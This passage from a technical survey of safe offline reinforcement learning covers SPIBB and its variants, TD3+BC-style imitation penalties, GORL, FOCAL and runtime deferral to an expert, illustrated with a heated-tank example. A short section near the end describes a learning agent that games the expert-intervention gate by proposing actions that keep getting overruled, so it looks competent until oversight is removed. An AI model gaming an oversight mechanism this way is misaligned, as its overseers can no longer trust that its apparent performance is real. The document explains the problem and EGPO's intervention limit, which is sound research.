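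The theorem assumes that the expert collected the data. Laroche and colleagues tested SPIBB without this assumption, on gridworld datasets generated by a policy that moved at random. Both versions of SPIBB still clearly outperformed the other methods, but they were not completely safe when the threshold was 10 or less and the dataset had 20 trajectories or fewer. The original now did slightly better than the capped version. Random data also made unconstrained learning safe with 100 or more trajectories, presumably because every action then appears fairly often.

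The next experiment used randomly generated environments, again with 100,000 runs, in which each action could lead to four possible states. The expert's quality ranged from 10% to 90% of the way between random behaviour and the best policy. With a 90% expert, only the two versions of SPIBB were safe by 1%-CVaR, and the capped version also had the highest mean.

With a 10% expert, the order reversed. Unconstrained learning and RaMDP had the best means and were the safest, while SPIBB was too cautious on small datasets and caught up only on larger ones. A weak expert is easy to beat, but SPIBB copies its poor choices until the counts pass the threshold. For example, a controller that chose each of the tank's three settings a third of the time would average only 2.3, while even constant low heat is worth 5. SPIBB would still reproduce that controller as long as all three actions were rare in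 the data.

### The helicopter

Laroche and colleagues used a simulated helicopter to test SPIBB-DQN on continuous states. The agent earns up to 10 for leaving the area near a target corner, and −1 if it flies too fast or leaves far from the target. The expert came from a DQN agent whose training in the simulator was stopped before it had fully learned the task. For each setting, the researchers did 300 training runs, 15 on each of 20 generated datasets.

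Ordinary DQN did much worse than the expert on average, and its 10%-CVaR was the worst possible. SPIBB-DQN had a better mean than the expert at every threshold from 1 up, and a better 10%-CVaR at every threshold from 8 up. The advantage held when the simulator was noisier. With less noise, the expert improved quickly, which left less to gain.

The evidence about the worst cases is weaker here than in the gridworld, because the worst 10% of 300 runs is 30 runs, which could all come from two unlucky datasets. Failures can also come from the random seed. In a preliminary test on a single dataset of 10,000 transitions, ordinary DQN learned very different policies with different seeds, while SPIBB-DQN was stable once its threshold reached 4.

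### Soft-SPIBB

A fixed threshold treats similar cases very differently. At N₀ = 10, the policy can't change the probability of an action with nine records at all, but it can change that of an action with ten completely. Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*, replaced the threshold with a budget. In every state, the new policy π must satisfy

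Σ e(s, a) · |π(a | s) − b(a | s)| ≤ ε

where the sum runs over the actions and e(s, a) is an error allowance that shrinks as 1/√N(s, a). Moving probability between well-recorded actions costs little, and moving it to or from a rare action costs more. SPIBB is the special case in which rare actions have an infinite allowance and the budget covers any change among common ones.

The exact version of Soft-SPIBB solves a small linear program in each state. An approximate version moves probability from the action with the lowest Q to the action with the largest gain in Q per unit of error. It then repeats this for the next-worst action until the budget runs out.

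Unlike SPIBB, this method can make a rare action more likely. In the tank example with high heat estimated at 9, suppose e is 1/√N and ε is 0.2. Moving all of the expert's probability for low heat to medium would use 0.7 × (0.158 + 0.289) = 0.31, which exceeds the budget of 0.2. Moving probability from low to high heat uses about twice as much of the budget per unit, but the estimated gain per unit is four times as large. The policy with the highest estimated value within the budget therefore raises the probability of high heat from 0.05 to 0.28. Its true value is 2.7, well below the expert's 4.8, and the tank overshoots in 5.6% of decisions instead of 1%. A smaller ε would limit the damage, but with any positive ε the method would still move probability to high heat first.

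Soft-SPIBB still did well in tests. In Nadjahi and colleagues' random environments with 50 states and an expert at 90% quality, the approximate version had a better mean and 1%-CVaR than both versions of SPIBB. Even by 0.1%-CVaR, it was slightly unsafe only with the strongest experts and fewer than 20 trajectories. The exact version did slightly better on average than the approximate one, but it was slightly less safe and took longer to compute.

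On the helicopter, with 300 runs, the approximate version also beat SPIBB-DQN on both measures and was less sensitive to its setting. At their best settings, both methods had a 10%-CVaR above the expert's mean. These tasks have no equivalent of the tank's lost batch, where two lucky results can hide a loss many times larger than the usual gain. In the random environments the only reward is 1 for reaching a goal, and the helicopter can lose at most 1.

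### A flaw in the guarantee and its repair

*Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations* (Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues, 2022) showed that Soft-SPIBB is not provably safe, contrary to the claim by Nadjahi and colleagues. The main proof for Soft-SPIBB assumes that uncertainty grows slowly along a run. When the expert is in control, the expected error allowance at the next step must be at most κ times the current one, for some κ below 1/γ.

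A state with one action and several equally likely next states breaks this assumption. Suppose the data contain 100 visits to such a state with two possible successors. Each successor then has about 50 visits, so its error allowance is √2 ≈ 1.41 times that of the first state. With a discount factor γ of 0.95, the assumption permits a factor of at most 1.05. Two successors are enough to violate it for any γ above about 0.71, and more successors violate it at lower values. The problem also arises in the random environments that Nadjahi and colleagues had used, where Scholl and colleagues found no expert and dataset that satisfied the assumption with a discount factor above 0.6.

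Nadjahi and colleagues had also proved a guarantee without this assumption, but it covers only "advantageous" policies. A policy is advantageous if, in every state, its action probabilities score at least as well as the expert's under the expert's estimated action values. Soft-SPIBB meets this condition if it stops after a single policy update, but not in general.

Even this proof needed a correction. It applies Hoeffding's inequality, which limits the error of an average of independent results, to action values computed from a model. Scholl and colleagues replaced those values with the average of the returns actually recorded after each pair. They then added the advantageous condition to the algorithm as a further constraint. If the recorded returns are independent, the repaired version loses at most

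εG / (1 − γ)

relative to the expert, with probability at least 1 − δ, where G limits the size of the return in a single run.

They also tried a version without a guarantee that counts only increases in an action's probability against the budget, much as the capped version of SPIBB limits only increases. They tested it on the random environments and on Wet Chicken, in which a boat gets more reward the closer it drifts to a waterfall but has to start again if it goes over. In 10,000 runs per method, this version had the best mean and 1%-CVaR of the SPIBB family on both tasks. The unrepaired Soft-SPIBB came next, slightly ahead of the repaired one, and the two original versions of SPIBB came last.

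Methods that lower the estimated value of uncertain actions, such as RaMDP, tended to have higher means. Methods that restrict the policy had better 1%-CVaRs, especially with little data. But all the Soft-SPIBB variants did best with δ set to 1, where a guarantee that holds with probability at least 1 − δ only has to hold with probability at least 0.

Scholl and colleagues therefore ran Wet Chicken again with settings that made the guarantees meaningful. They wanted a margin of 8 for an expert with a performance of 29.5, and calculated that SPIBB would need a threshold of 1,832,114 records per state-action pair. (With V at exactly 20, the theorem gives about 2.1 million.) Although the environment has only 25 states and five actions, SPIBB would return the expert unless the dataset had far more than 10 million steps, so they left SPIBB out.

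The table gives the 1%-CVaR of the methods they did test. Two columns show the repaired Soft-SPIBB, the first with Hoeffding's inequality and the second with a bound by Maurer and Pontil that accounts for the variance of the returns. DUIPI lowers each action value by a multiple of its estimated standard deviation.

| Steps in the dataset | Repaired, Hoeffding | Repaired, variance-based | DUIPI | DUIPI's guaranteed level |
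|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 29.6 | 29.6 | 29.7 | 25.2 |
| 100,000 | 30.4 | 30.9 | 30.1 | 29.5 |
| 500,000 | 31.4 | 33.7 | 37.7 | 37.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 32.1 | 35.4 | 38.0 | 37.6 |

The guaranteed level for the repaired Soft-SPIBB was 21.5 throughout. With 5,000 steps, all three methods stayed close to the expert. They improved on it substantially only with hundreds of thousands of steps. The best possible policy scores 43.1. No run fell below its guaranteed level, although the settings allowed 1% of runs to do so, which suggests that the bounds are still too loose.

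DUIPI's results look best, but its guarantee is weaker than it appears because it assumes normally distributed action values and ignores correlations between their errors. High heat in the tank brings frequent small gains and rare large losses, so its returns are far from normally distributed.

Under the variance-based bound, high heat in the tank would still be highly uncertain, even though two identical lucky results have zero variance. The bound includes a term that shrinks as 1/(N − 1), and for only two records this term is larger than Hoeffding's whole allowance.

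### Tighter bounds

Much of SPIBB's required count comes from the factor 2^S, which allows for every possible set of next states. *More for Less* (Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues, 2023) removes this factor by rewriting the environment as a series of yes-or-no steps. Suppose an action can lead to states 1, 2, 3 or 4. The first step determines whether the next state is 1. If not, the second determines whether it is 2, and if not, the third determines whether it is 3 or 4. Because each step has only two outcomes, the count has to allow for far fewer sets of next states.

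The rewriting adds artificial states, up to a total of about S²A, but the required count per pair then grows with the logarithm of the number of states rather than in proportion to it. Every policy has the same expected return in both versions of the environment. Only the proof uses the rewriting, so SPIBB itself runs unchanged and gains a stronger guarantee. Wienhöft and colleagues report that their bounds substantially reduced the data SPIBB needed on standard benchmarks.

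The saving is modest in small environments and large in big ones. In the gridworld formula, the logarithm is 25.6, and the factor 2^S contributes 17.3 of it. Removing this factor would still leave about 2.7 million records per pair. With 1,000 states and four actions, the factor contributes 693 of the logarithm's 705.

*Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (2025) keeps SPIBB's rule for rare state-action pairs and uses parametric structure in the environment to learn more from the same records. *Decision-Point Guided Safe Policy Improvement* (2024) changes the expert's policy only at pairs with enough records, and proves a bound that depends on the number of those pairs rather than on the total number of states and actions. The bound helps most when the environment is large but the expert visits only a small part of it.

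None of these changes removes the factor 1/ζ² from SPIBB's count, so each extra decimal place of precision in the margin still requires 100 times as many records. *Deep SPI* (2025) calls the required number "gigantic" and argues that it makes SPIBB's update intractable in complex settings. It also notes that a dataset of images is unlikely to contain every state-action pair even once. With exact counts, an agent that learns from camera images would therefore copy the expert nearly everywhere.

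## Adding an imitation term to the reward objective

Many methods for continuous control subtract a penalty from the reward objective instead of counting records as SPIBB does. The penalty grows as the agent's action moves away from the recorded action or the expert's, and the imitation weight sets how strongly it counts against expected reward. A large enough error in the value estimates can still outweigh the penalty.

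### TD3+BC

Fujimoto and Gu (2021), in *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, added such a penalty to TD3, an algorithm for continuous actions. TD3 trains an actor, the neural network that chooses actions, and two critics, networks that estimate action values. Its actor normally maximises Q(s, π(s)), where π(s) is the action it chooses in state s. In the new version, TD3+BC, the actor maximises the average over the dataset of

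λQ(s, π(s)) − (π(s) − a)²

where a is the action recorded in state s. The first term pulls the actor towards actions that the critic rates highly. The second is behaviour cloning, and it pulls the actor back towards the data. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends the method for teaching because it puts the central trade-off of offline reinforcement learning in one line.

The number λ makes the two terms comparable. If actions range from −1 to 1, the squared difference is at most 4, whereas Q can be any size because it depends on the rewards. Fujimoto and Gu therefore set

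λ = α / (average of |Q| over the recorded state-action pairs)

with α = 2.5. If every reward becomes ten times larger, Q also grows tenfold, λ shrinks to a tenth, and the balance stays the same. But the scaling doesn't handle every change of reward. Adding 1 to each reward in a task that never ends leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. With γ = 0.9, it also adds 10 to every action value. If the values averaged 5 before, they now average 15, and the reward term counts for only a third as much.

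The critics learn exactly as in TD3. *SelfBC* (2024) gives their target as

r + γ · min(Q₁(s′, a′), Q₂(s′, a′))

where Q₁ and Q₂ are the two critics' estimates and a′ is the actor's action in the next state plus a little random noise. Taking the smaller estimate reduces overestimation, although the two critics, like the members of any ensemble, can agree and still be wrong. The imitation term doesn't appear in this target, unlike SPIBB's rule, which changes the target itself. It acts indirectly, by keeping a′ close to actions for which the critics have data.

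The only other change is to rescale each state reading to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of about 1 over the dataset.

Fujimoto and Gu tested TD3+BC on 15 D4RL datasets from three simulated robots, with scores on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 100 is an expert. TD3+BC averaged 65.3, compared with 39.7 for behaviour cloning. Fisher-BRC, a more complicated method that also trains a model of the recorded behaviour, averaged 65.0. Conservative Q-learning (CQL), which lowers the estimated values of actions outside the data, averaged 51.0, although its published code scored lower in these tests than in the original CQL paper. TD3+BC trained in 39 minutes, Fisher-BRC in just over two hours and CQL in just over four.

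Without the imitation term, performance was poor on every dataset except some of those from random policies. The exact weight, set by α, mattered less. Varying α between 2 and 3 made almost no difference, but scores on some tasks fell at α = 1, which favours imitation, or at α = 4, which favours reward.

A policy trained offline can do much worse in some episodes than its average score suggests, which is a problem for safety. Fujimoto and Gu ran each trained policy for ten episodes and compared the worst episode with the mean. The gap was small for TD3 trained by trial and error, but large for every offline method, including TD3+BC. The TD3+BC actor always chooses the same action in the same state, so random action choices can't explain the differences between its episodes. Fujimoto and Gu suspect that the policies reach states outside the data and generalise badly there. Performance also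 depended on exactly when training stopped, which is hard to choose well if nobody can test the policy first.

### How a steep error outweighs the penalty

It is often easier to put the weight on the imitation term, as *Improving TD3-BC* (2022) does:

Q(s, π(s)) − w(π(s) − a)²

Here w is the imitation weight, equal to 1/λ in the earlier formula, so a larger w means more imitation.

Suppose the tank's heater has a dial from 0 to 1 instead of three settings. In one state, the safety expert sets the dial to 0.2, and the critic estimates that the value rises in a straight line with slope g as the dial goes up. If the agent is penalised for departing from the expert, it chooses the setting a that maximises

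ga − w(a − 0.2)²

The slope of this expression is g − 2w(a − 0.2), which is zero at

a = 0.2 + g / (2w)

| Estimated slope g | Imitation weight w | Chosen setting |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 0.3 |
| 8 | 4 | 1 (the formula gives 1.2) |
| 8 | 40 | 0.3 |
| 0.8 | 40 | 0.21 |

If the true slope is 0.8, a weight of 4 allows a modest improvement on the expert. But if the critic wrongly estimates a slope of 8 in a rarely seen state, the same weight lets the agent turn the dial all the way up. A weight of 40 would hold the dial at 0.3 there, but in states where the slope of 0.8 is correct, the agent would barely move from the expert's setting. TD3+BC's scaling of Q doesn't solve this, because an error in one rare state hardly changes the average of |Q| over the dataset.

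A hard gate would prevent the error. If the state has too few records, the agent uses 0.2, whatever the critic estimates. *Decision-Point Guided Safe Policy Improvement* uses such a gate.

A gate based on state counts can miss a rare action such as high heat. Gates are also abrupt, since one more record can move the dial from 0.2 to 1. A penalty instead changes the action gradually as the estimates change, which suits a network that learns in small steps.

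### Imitating a safety expert where states are rare

TD3+BC applies the same weight everywhere. In their 2022 workshop paper, Verma and colleagues modified it so that the agent also imitates a safety expert in rare states. One simple objective that fits the description, though not necessarily the one they used, is

λQ(s, π(s)) − (π(s) − a)² − u(s)(π(s) − e(s))²

where e(s) is the expert's action and u(s) is a weight that is large in rare states and close to zero in common ones.

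The abstracts of the 2022 and 2024 papers describe the rule differently. In the 2022 version, the agent imitates the expert in rare states "while maximizing the long-term reward", which suggests a soft penalty. In the 2024 version, it imitates the expert in those states and maximises reward elsewhere, which suggests a hard gate. The difference matters for the tank's dial when the critic's slope is falsely steep, because the agent could still turn the heater to full power under a soft penalty but would aim for 0.2 under a hard gate.

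Verma and colleagues report that, across two sets of benchmark datasets, the 2022 method did better than TD3+BC on some control tasks and about as well on others. They also report that it was less likely to take unsafe actions where data was sparse. For the 2024 version, they claim that guided algorithms can outperform their unguided counterparts and still earn competitive rewards. Neither abstract gives numbers for these results, the threshold for a rare state, the source of the expert or the definition of an unsafe action. The abstracts are therefore weak evidence about how much safety the expert adds.

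Even a hard gate in the training objective doesn't ensure that the finished agent will copy the expert in rare states. Offline training takes its states from the dataset, so a state with two records among a million rarely appears in training, and the network may apply what it learned in common states to the rare one. A state with no records never appears unless engineers generate it artificially and use the expert to label it with an action.

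### Recorded actions or a separate expert

A method that imitates the dataset copies whoever produced it. *Expert or not?* (2025) points out that datasets often mix expert behaviour with behaviour irrelevant to the task, and that behaviour cloning can then perform poorly. The value term in TD3+BC can correct some of the resulting errors, but only where the critic's estimates are good.

Near the tank's limit, imitating the records and imitating the expert have similar effects because the two nearly match. But suppose the tank reached a still higher temperature only twice, both times because an operator had left it on high heat. High heat is the only action recorded in that state, so an imitation term based on the records would pull the agent towards it, whereas a safety expert would turn the heat down. Some states are rare because people reached them by mistake, and an agent that imitates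 the records in those states will repeat the mistake.

A separate expert may also be reliable only in part of the state space. A rule that turns the heater down near the temperature limit is useful there but doesn't help finish a batch. *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Agents with Local Guides* (2024) studies such experts for agents that still learn by trial and error. Each of these experts, called a guide, has a weight for every state. If engineers know exactly where the guide is reliable, the weight is 1 in those states and 0 elsewhere, which makes it a hard gate. Several guides can cover separate regions, and even together they don't have to be able to complete the task, because the agent learns the rest through reinforcement learning. Engineers set this gate from what they know about the guide, without needing any counts.

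*Integrating Domain Knowledge for handling Limited Data in Offline RL* (2024) uses domain knowledge when the dataset covers too few states. Its example is Mountain Car, in which a simulated car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. CQL underperformed when it learned from only the first 10% of an expert's dataset. Every action in such a dataset may be good, but the agent still learns little about how to act in states outside it.

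Close imitation can also hold an agent back when the data are good. Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Heteroskedastic Data via Support Constraints*, consider datasets in which behaviour varies much more in some states than in others. They use a support constraint, which lets the agent choose freely among the actions that the recorded policy was reasonably likely to take, but no others. In the tank, a support constraint would let the agent always choose medium heat, even though the operators chose it only 22% of the time. Whether it would exclude high heat depends on whether 2 uses in 54 count as reasonably likely. Their method reweights the data in CQL and trains an additional policy to find poor actions that are common in the records. They report improvements on Atari games, navigation and robot manipulation from images.

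### When the average of two safe actions is unsafe

A squared penalty works badly when there are several good but very different actions. Suppose a car approaches an obstacle, and half of the recorded drivers steered left (−0.5) and half steered right (+0.5). A policy that always steers right has a squared error of 0 on half of the records and 1 on the other half, for an average of 0.5. A policy that drives straight ahead has a squared error of 0.25 on every record. Behaviour cloning with a squared penalty therefore trains the car to drive into the obstacle.

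The same thing can happen with a consistent safety expert. If the expert always steers right and the recorded drivers always steered left, two equal penalties balance at 0, which is straight ahead. The value term can also cause this. Suppose the expert steers right at +0.5, but the critic's value estimate rises toward the left, with a slope of −1. With w = 1, the formula from the heater example gives 0.5 − 1/2 = 0, again straight ahead.

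An accurate critic would give driving straight a very low value and so push the agent to one side. But if the recorded drivers all avoided the obstacle, the data contain no collisions, and the critic has to estimate the value of driving straight from the two recorded actions on either side of it. Linear interpolation between their high values would give the collision a high value too.

SPIBB doesn't have this problem because it mixes probabilities instead of actions. An agent that steers left with probability 0.5 and right with probability 0.5 never chooses to drive straight.

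*Constraint-Adaptive Policy Switching for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also chooses between complete actions. Its method, CAPS, trains several policies that share part of their network. One is trained to maximise reward, one to minimise cost, and the others are trained on different mixtures of the two. In each state, CAPS discards the proposed actions that are predicted to break the cost limit and takes the remaining action with the highest predicted reward. It behaved safely on a larger share of 38 benchmark tasks than the methods it was compared with.

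Choosing one action at a time is not always enough. If the agent switches between left and right at every step, the car zigzags and may still hit the obstacle. The agent also has to keep to one side long enough to get around it.

### GORL: learning a weight for each record

A single weight for the whole dataset is a compromise. It should be high where the recorded actions are good and lower where they are poor. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Hundreds Guide Millions*, learn a different weight for each record with the help of a few hundred expert demonstrations. Their method, Guided Offline RL (GORL), adds a small guiding network to an existing algorithm. For TD3+BC, the network takes the squared distance between the actor's action and the recorded action, and outputs an imitation weight. Each round of training has three steps:

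1. Make a trial update of the actor on a batch from the main dataset, using the current weights.
2. Measure how far the updated actor is from the expert's actions on a batch of demonstrations, and adjust the guiding network to reduce this distance.
3. Go back to the actor as it was before the trial, and update it with the new weights.

Yang and colleagues prove that the guiding network gives more weight to a record if imitating it would also move the actor closer to the demonstrations. They also prove that, as the number of demonstrations grows, the average direction they give approaches the one behaviour cloning would follow with unlimited demonstrations. They call this direction "optimal", although behaviour cloning is only as good as the expert.

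At any point in training, these weights depend only on how far a record's action is from the actor's, so they don't measure how well the data covers a state. GORL encourages imitation of records that resemble expert behaviour, whereas Verma and colleagues encourage imitation of the expert in rare states. Under GORL, a poor action in a rare state would tend to get a low weight, leaving the agent to rely on a critic trained on little data there.

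Yang and colleagues used 200 expert transitions alongside main datasets of roughly 100,000 to a million transitions. On 12 D4RL datasets with simulated running robots, GORL raised TD3+BC's average score from 58.3 to 63.0. It also improved the totals of three other algorithms, including CQL, and added about 2% to training time on average. On eight datasets with a robotic hand, TD3+BC's total rose from 92.1 to 123.9, but almost all of the gain came from two datasets where the hand manipulates a pen. Scores on the other six stayed close to zero.

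The table compares GORL against fixed imitation weights. A weight of 1 is ordinary TD3+BC. "Medium" data come from a partly trained policy, and "medium-expert" data also include an expert's records.

| Dataset | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1 | GORL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, random | 32.5 | 24.9 | 19.3 | 14.6 | 11.2 | 16.5 |
| Hopper, medium | 0.6 | 41.0 | 81.0 | 64.6 | 59.8 | 67.1 |
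| Walker2d, medium | 0.9 | 1.9 | 54.0 | 85.2 | 83.9 | 85.7 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-expert | 6.5 | 44.9 | 71.0 | 75.7 | 91.8 | 95.6 |
| Average of all 12 | 14.0 | 30.5 | 55.4 | 58.4 | 58.3 | 63.0 |

GORL outperformed every fixed weight that was applied to all the datasets. The best of these was 0.9, with an average score of 58.7. The best weight varied widely between datasets. Agents trained on random data did best with little or no imitation, while scores on Walker2d collapsed at a weight of 0.1. Picking the best fixed weight for each dataset would give an average of 67.7, higher than GORL's, but this would require test runs in the environment, and some of the advantage would come from picking lucky scores. GORL's main benefit is therefore that it avoids this tuning.

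When Yang and colleagues added the 200 expert transitions to the main dataset, performance usually fell. But with 100,000 expert transitions, mixing them in worked better than using them as a guide, as GORL does. Agents trained only on expert data scored poorly until they had about 10,000 transitions.

All of these scores measure reward. The expert in GORL is a policy that earns high returns, and the experiments don't test whether its guidance prevents accidents.

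### FOCAL: separate objectives for safe and unsafe states

In *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance*, Keswani, Kumar and colleagues (2026) divide states by danger instead of coverage. They call a state feasible if some policy could satisfy the safety constraint at every later step. Their method, FOCAL, learns a reward critic and a hazard critic, Q_h, from the dataset. Q_h estimates the worst violation to come. A step without a cost counts as −1 and a step with one counts as 25, so an estimate of zero or less means the agent can probably stay safe.

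For each record, the actor minimises one of two expressions, where a is the recorded action and â is the actor's version of it:

- In a feasible state: (â − a)² − λ_r Q_r(s, â), which favours higher reward.
- In an infeasible state: (â − a)² + λ_h Q_h(s, â), which favours a smaller violation.

The multipliers λ_r and λ_h scale the reward critic Q_r and the hazard critic in the same way as λ in TD3+BC. FOCAL ignores records in which the state seems feasible but the action seems unsafe. For example, if the tank's data included an overshoot, the actor would not learn to imitate the action that caused it, provided the hazard critic rated the action as unsafe.

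FOCAL therefore has a hard gate between reward and safety, but only a soft penalty for moving away from the data. It has no separate safety expert. Keswani and colleagues show that the best action in a feasible state is a + (λ_r/2) times the critic's slope at that action. This is the formula from the heater example, with w = 1/λ_r and the recorded action in place of the expert's.

They also prove that the action can move at most λ_r L/2 from the recorded one, where L is the steepest slope of the learned reward critic. If the critic wrongly estimates a slope of 8, L is at least 8, so the limit loosens as the error gets worse. The proof covers only the actions the actor aims for in training, not those it produces in operation.

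The gate is only as accurate as the hazard critic. If both recorded uses of high heat in the tank ended well, neither has a cost, and nothing in those records would lead the hazard critic to rate high heat as dangerous. The state would count as feasible, and the reward term would encourage the agent to turn up the heat.

FOCAL's actor is a conditional variational autoencoder, a network that turns a state and a random code into an action. Different codes can produce different actions, so the network can represent both steering left and steering right without averaging them. In operation, FOCAL draws several codes (16 in one set of experiments) and generates an action from each. It discards the actions that the hazard critic rates as unsafe and takes the remaining one with the highest estimated reward. If all are rated unsafe, it takes the least hazardous. Near a violation, it also draws codes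 from a narrower range, which produces more typical actions. On each of four tasks, adjusting the range this way met the cost limit and earned at least as much reward as any fixed range that also met it.

A common alternative to FOCAL's objective is advantage-weighted regression, which clones recorded actions, weighting each by exp(A/τ). A is the action's estimated advantage over the state's usual value, and τ is the temperature setting. If the critic overestimates A by 3τ, the weight becomes about 20 times too large, so a few bad estimates can dominate an update. In FOCAL, the effect of an error grows only in proportion to its size. Keswani and colleagues tried both objectives on two tasks with everything else unchanged. During training, the cost rose above the limit several times with advantage-weighted regression but stayed below it with FOCAL's objective.

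They then compared FOCAL with seven other methods on 26 tasks from the DSRL benchmark. The table includes plain behaviour cloning and FISOR, an earlier method that also separates feasible from infeasible states. Rewards are relative to the range in each dataset, and a cost of 1 is the maximum allowed.

| Task group | Cloning: reward, cost | FISOR: reward, cost | FOCAL: reward, cost |
|---|---|---|---|
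| Safety-Gymnasium, 9 tasks | 0.49, 7.67 | 0.33, 0.39 | 0.47, 0.39 |
| Bullet-Safety-Gym, 8 tasks | 0.72, 10.58 | 0.39, 0.10 | 0.54, 0.17 |
| MetaDrive, 9 tasks | 0.40, 3.21 | 0.36, 0.25 | 0.35, 0.70 |

Behaviour cloning's average cost was several times the limit because it copied the unsafe behaviour in the datasets. Only FOCAL and FISOR kept their average cost within the limit on every task. FOCAL earned more reward than FISOR on the first two groups. On MetaDrive, a driving simulator, FOCAL earned about the same reward as FISOR at nearly three times the cost. FOCAL was also much faster, taking 1.43 seconds for 1,000 steps on one task, compared with about 18 for FISOR.

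In these results, "safe" means that the average cost over three training runs, with 20 episodes each, was no more than the limit. Individual runs could still exceed it. On a task where a simulated car drives past hazards to a goal, FOCAL's average cost was 0.65, with a standard deviation of 1.10 across the three runs. Since costs can't be negative, one run's cost must have been nearly twice the limit and the other two almost zero.

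## Handing control to the expert during operation

An imitation penalty shapes a policy in training, but it can't block a bad action once the finished agent is running. Runtime deferral adds a gate between the agent and the machine, which works as a loop:

1. The agent observes the state and proposes an action.
2. The gate tests the state, the proposed action or both.
3. If the proposal passes, the machine carries it out. If it fails, the expert acts instead.
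4. The program stores the state, the action, the result and a note of who acted.
5. The gate tests again at the next step, and control returns to the agent when its proposals pass.
6. From time to time the agent trains on the stored data, so it should need the expert less often.

Variants of DAgger, which trains a policy on an expert's labels, record what the expert would have done in every state, whether the expert or the policy was in control. Other methods record only the action the machine carried out.

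### Disagreement, doubt and danger

One kind of gate compares the agent's action with the expert's and hands control to the expert if the squared distance between them exceeds a threshold. It needs the expert's action at every step, which is easy for a rule-based controller to provide but tiring for a person. To avoid this, an earlier method, SafeDAgger, trains a network to predict when the agent and expert will disagree. Menda and colleagues point out a deeper problem with using one threshold for every state, since a steering error that is harmless on an empty road can be fatal next to a wall.

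EnsembleDAgger also measures the agent's uncertainty by the disagreement within an ensemble of networks. The agent acts only if the networks output similar actions and their average is close to the expert's action.

Menda and colleagues compared the two tests on an inverted pendulum, with the thresholds set so that each test let the agent act in the same share of states. The doubt test allowed it to act near recorded states. The disagreement test also allowed it to act in scattered, often dangerous places where the agent's untrained guess happened to match the expert. Under the doubt test, the agent took the pendulum to the edge of the familiar states before the expert took over, which produced useful new data. The trained agent could stabilise the pendulum alone from a much wider range of starting positions.

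The HalfCheetah experiments used an ensemble of five networks trained for seven rounds, with each setting repeated 100 times. For the same loss in the joint score of agent and expert, the doubt test produced a better agent than the disagreement test. Using both tests was the most cautious option and always raised the joint score. But HalfCheetah has no defined failures, so the score is only a stand-in for safety.

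The doubt test misses an agent that is confidently wrong, such as one that has seen two lucky results from high heat. The disagreement test would usually catch it, because the expert chooses high heat only 5% of the time.

Peng, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Driving via Expert Guided Policy Optimization*, measure disagreement by probability instead of distance. Their method, EGPO, lets the agent act if the expert would choose the same action with probability at least η. For the tank, η = 0.1 blocks high heat and allows medium, which the expert chooses with probability 0.25. With η = 0.3, the gate would block medium heat too, and the agent could no longer improve on the expert by always using it.

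A gate can also respond to danger directly. Peng and colleagues tried a rule that called the expert whenever the car came too close to another vehicle or to the edge of the road. Agents trained this way completed 57% of test drives, while those trained with the probability gate completed 85% and had fewer collisions. Peng and colleagues explain that it is hard to write rules for every dangerous situation. A rule based on distance alone ignores the car's speed, so the result doesn't rule out danger gates in general.

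### Handing over in time

A car travelling at 20 m/s that brakes at 5 m/s² needs 20² / (2 × 5) = 40 m to stop. If the expert takes over 30 m from a stationary obstacle and brakes at once, the car still hits the obstacle at 10 m/s. A gate that runs ten times a second must also allow for the 2 m the car covers between tests, so it has to hand over at 42 m or earlier. If the expert is a human driver who takes 1.5 s to react, the car travels another 30 m before it starts braking.

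Stopping distance grows with the square of the speed. At 10 m/s the car needs only 10 m to stop, so a gate set to 42 m would interrupt the agent unnecessarily.

A disagreement gate hands over control when the agent's proposed action differs too much from the expert's, so the timing depends on what the expert would do. If the expert would start braking 45 m from an obstacle and the agent proposes to keep going, the expert takes over at that point. A doubt gate responds to the agent's uncertainty, which isn't tied to the stopping distance and may rise only when the obstacle is already close.

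Geiger and Straehle (2022), in *Fail-Safe Adversarial Generative Imitation Learning*, use a safety test on each action to decide when a fallback takes over. An action passes only if some fallback manoeuvre, such as an emergency stop or a swerve, would still keep the car safe afterwards, whatever other drivers do within their maximum speed and acceleration. The car stores the last fallback that passed and carries it out if it finds no safe action at the next step, so a car that starts with a safe option always has one.

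Because there are infinitely many possible actions, the computer checks a sample and uses a limit on how quickly the safety margin can change to work out which nearby actions are also safe. For example, if an action leaves a margin of 4 m, and the margin changes by at most 2 m per unit of acceleration, every action within 2 units is safe too. The guarantee holds only if the assumed limits on the other drivers are correct. Geiger and Straehle acknowledge that planning for the worst case can make the car overly cautious.

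### Switching back and forth

Control can also switch between the agent and the expert too often. Suppose the gate hands control to the expert when doubt exceeds 0.5. If the doubt over five steps is 0.48, 0.52, 0.49, 0.53 and 0.47, control switches four times. If the agent would steer left around an obstacle and the expert would steer right, the car may drive straight at it, although either driver alone would have avoided it.

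Engineers often prevent this with two thresholds. If the expert takes over above 0.5 and returns control only below 0.4, the same five readings cause one handover. A minimum time in control has a similar effect. Either change gives the expert more time in control, so the agent collects less experience of its own.

### Agents that provoke a takeover

An agent that keeps learning can exploit the gate. Suppose the tank's expert always chose medium heat. An agent that proposed high heat and was overruled every time would earn a reward of 6 per decision, the same as an agent that proposed medium heat. It would look competent until the expert was removed, and then it would fail.

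EGPO limits the expected number of interventions per episode to a number C. The agent maximises

expected return − λ · (expected interventions − C)

where λ is a price that rises when the agent exceeds the limit. With a price of 1, the tank agent that is always overruled gets 5 per decision, apart from the constant term λC, while the one that proposes medium heat still gets 6. In the driving experiments, C was 20 steps in an episode of up to 1,500.

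Adjusting λ by the current excess alone makes it swing up and down, which destabilises training. Peng and colleagues therefore set λ with a PID controller, a standard tool in process control, which combines the current excess, its accumulated total and its rate of change.

Without the limit on interventions, the agent learned to drive straight towards the edge of the road and completed none of the test drives. With the limit but without the PID controller, it completed 67%, compared with 85% for the full method.

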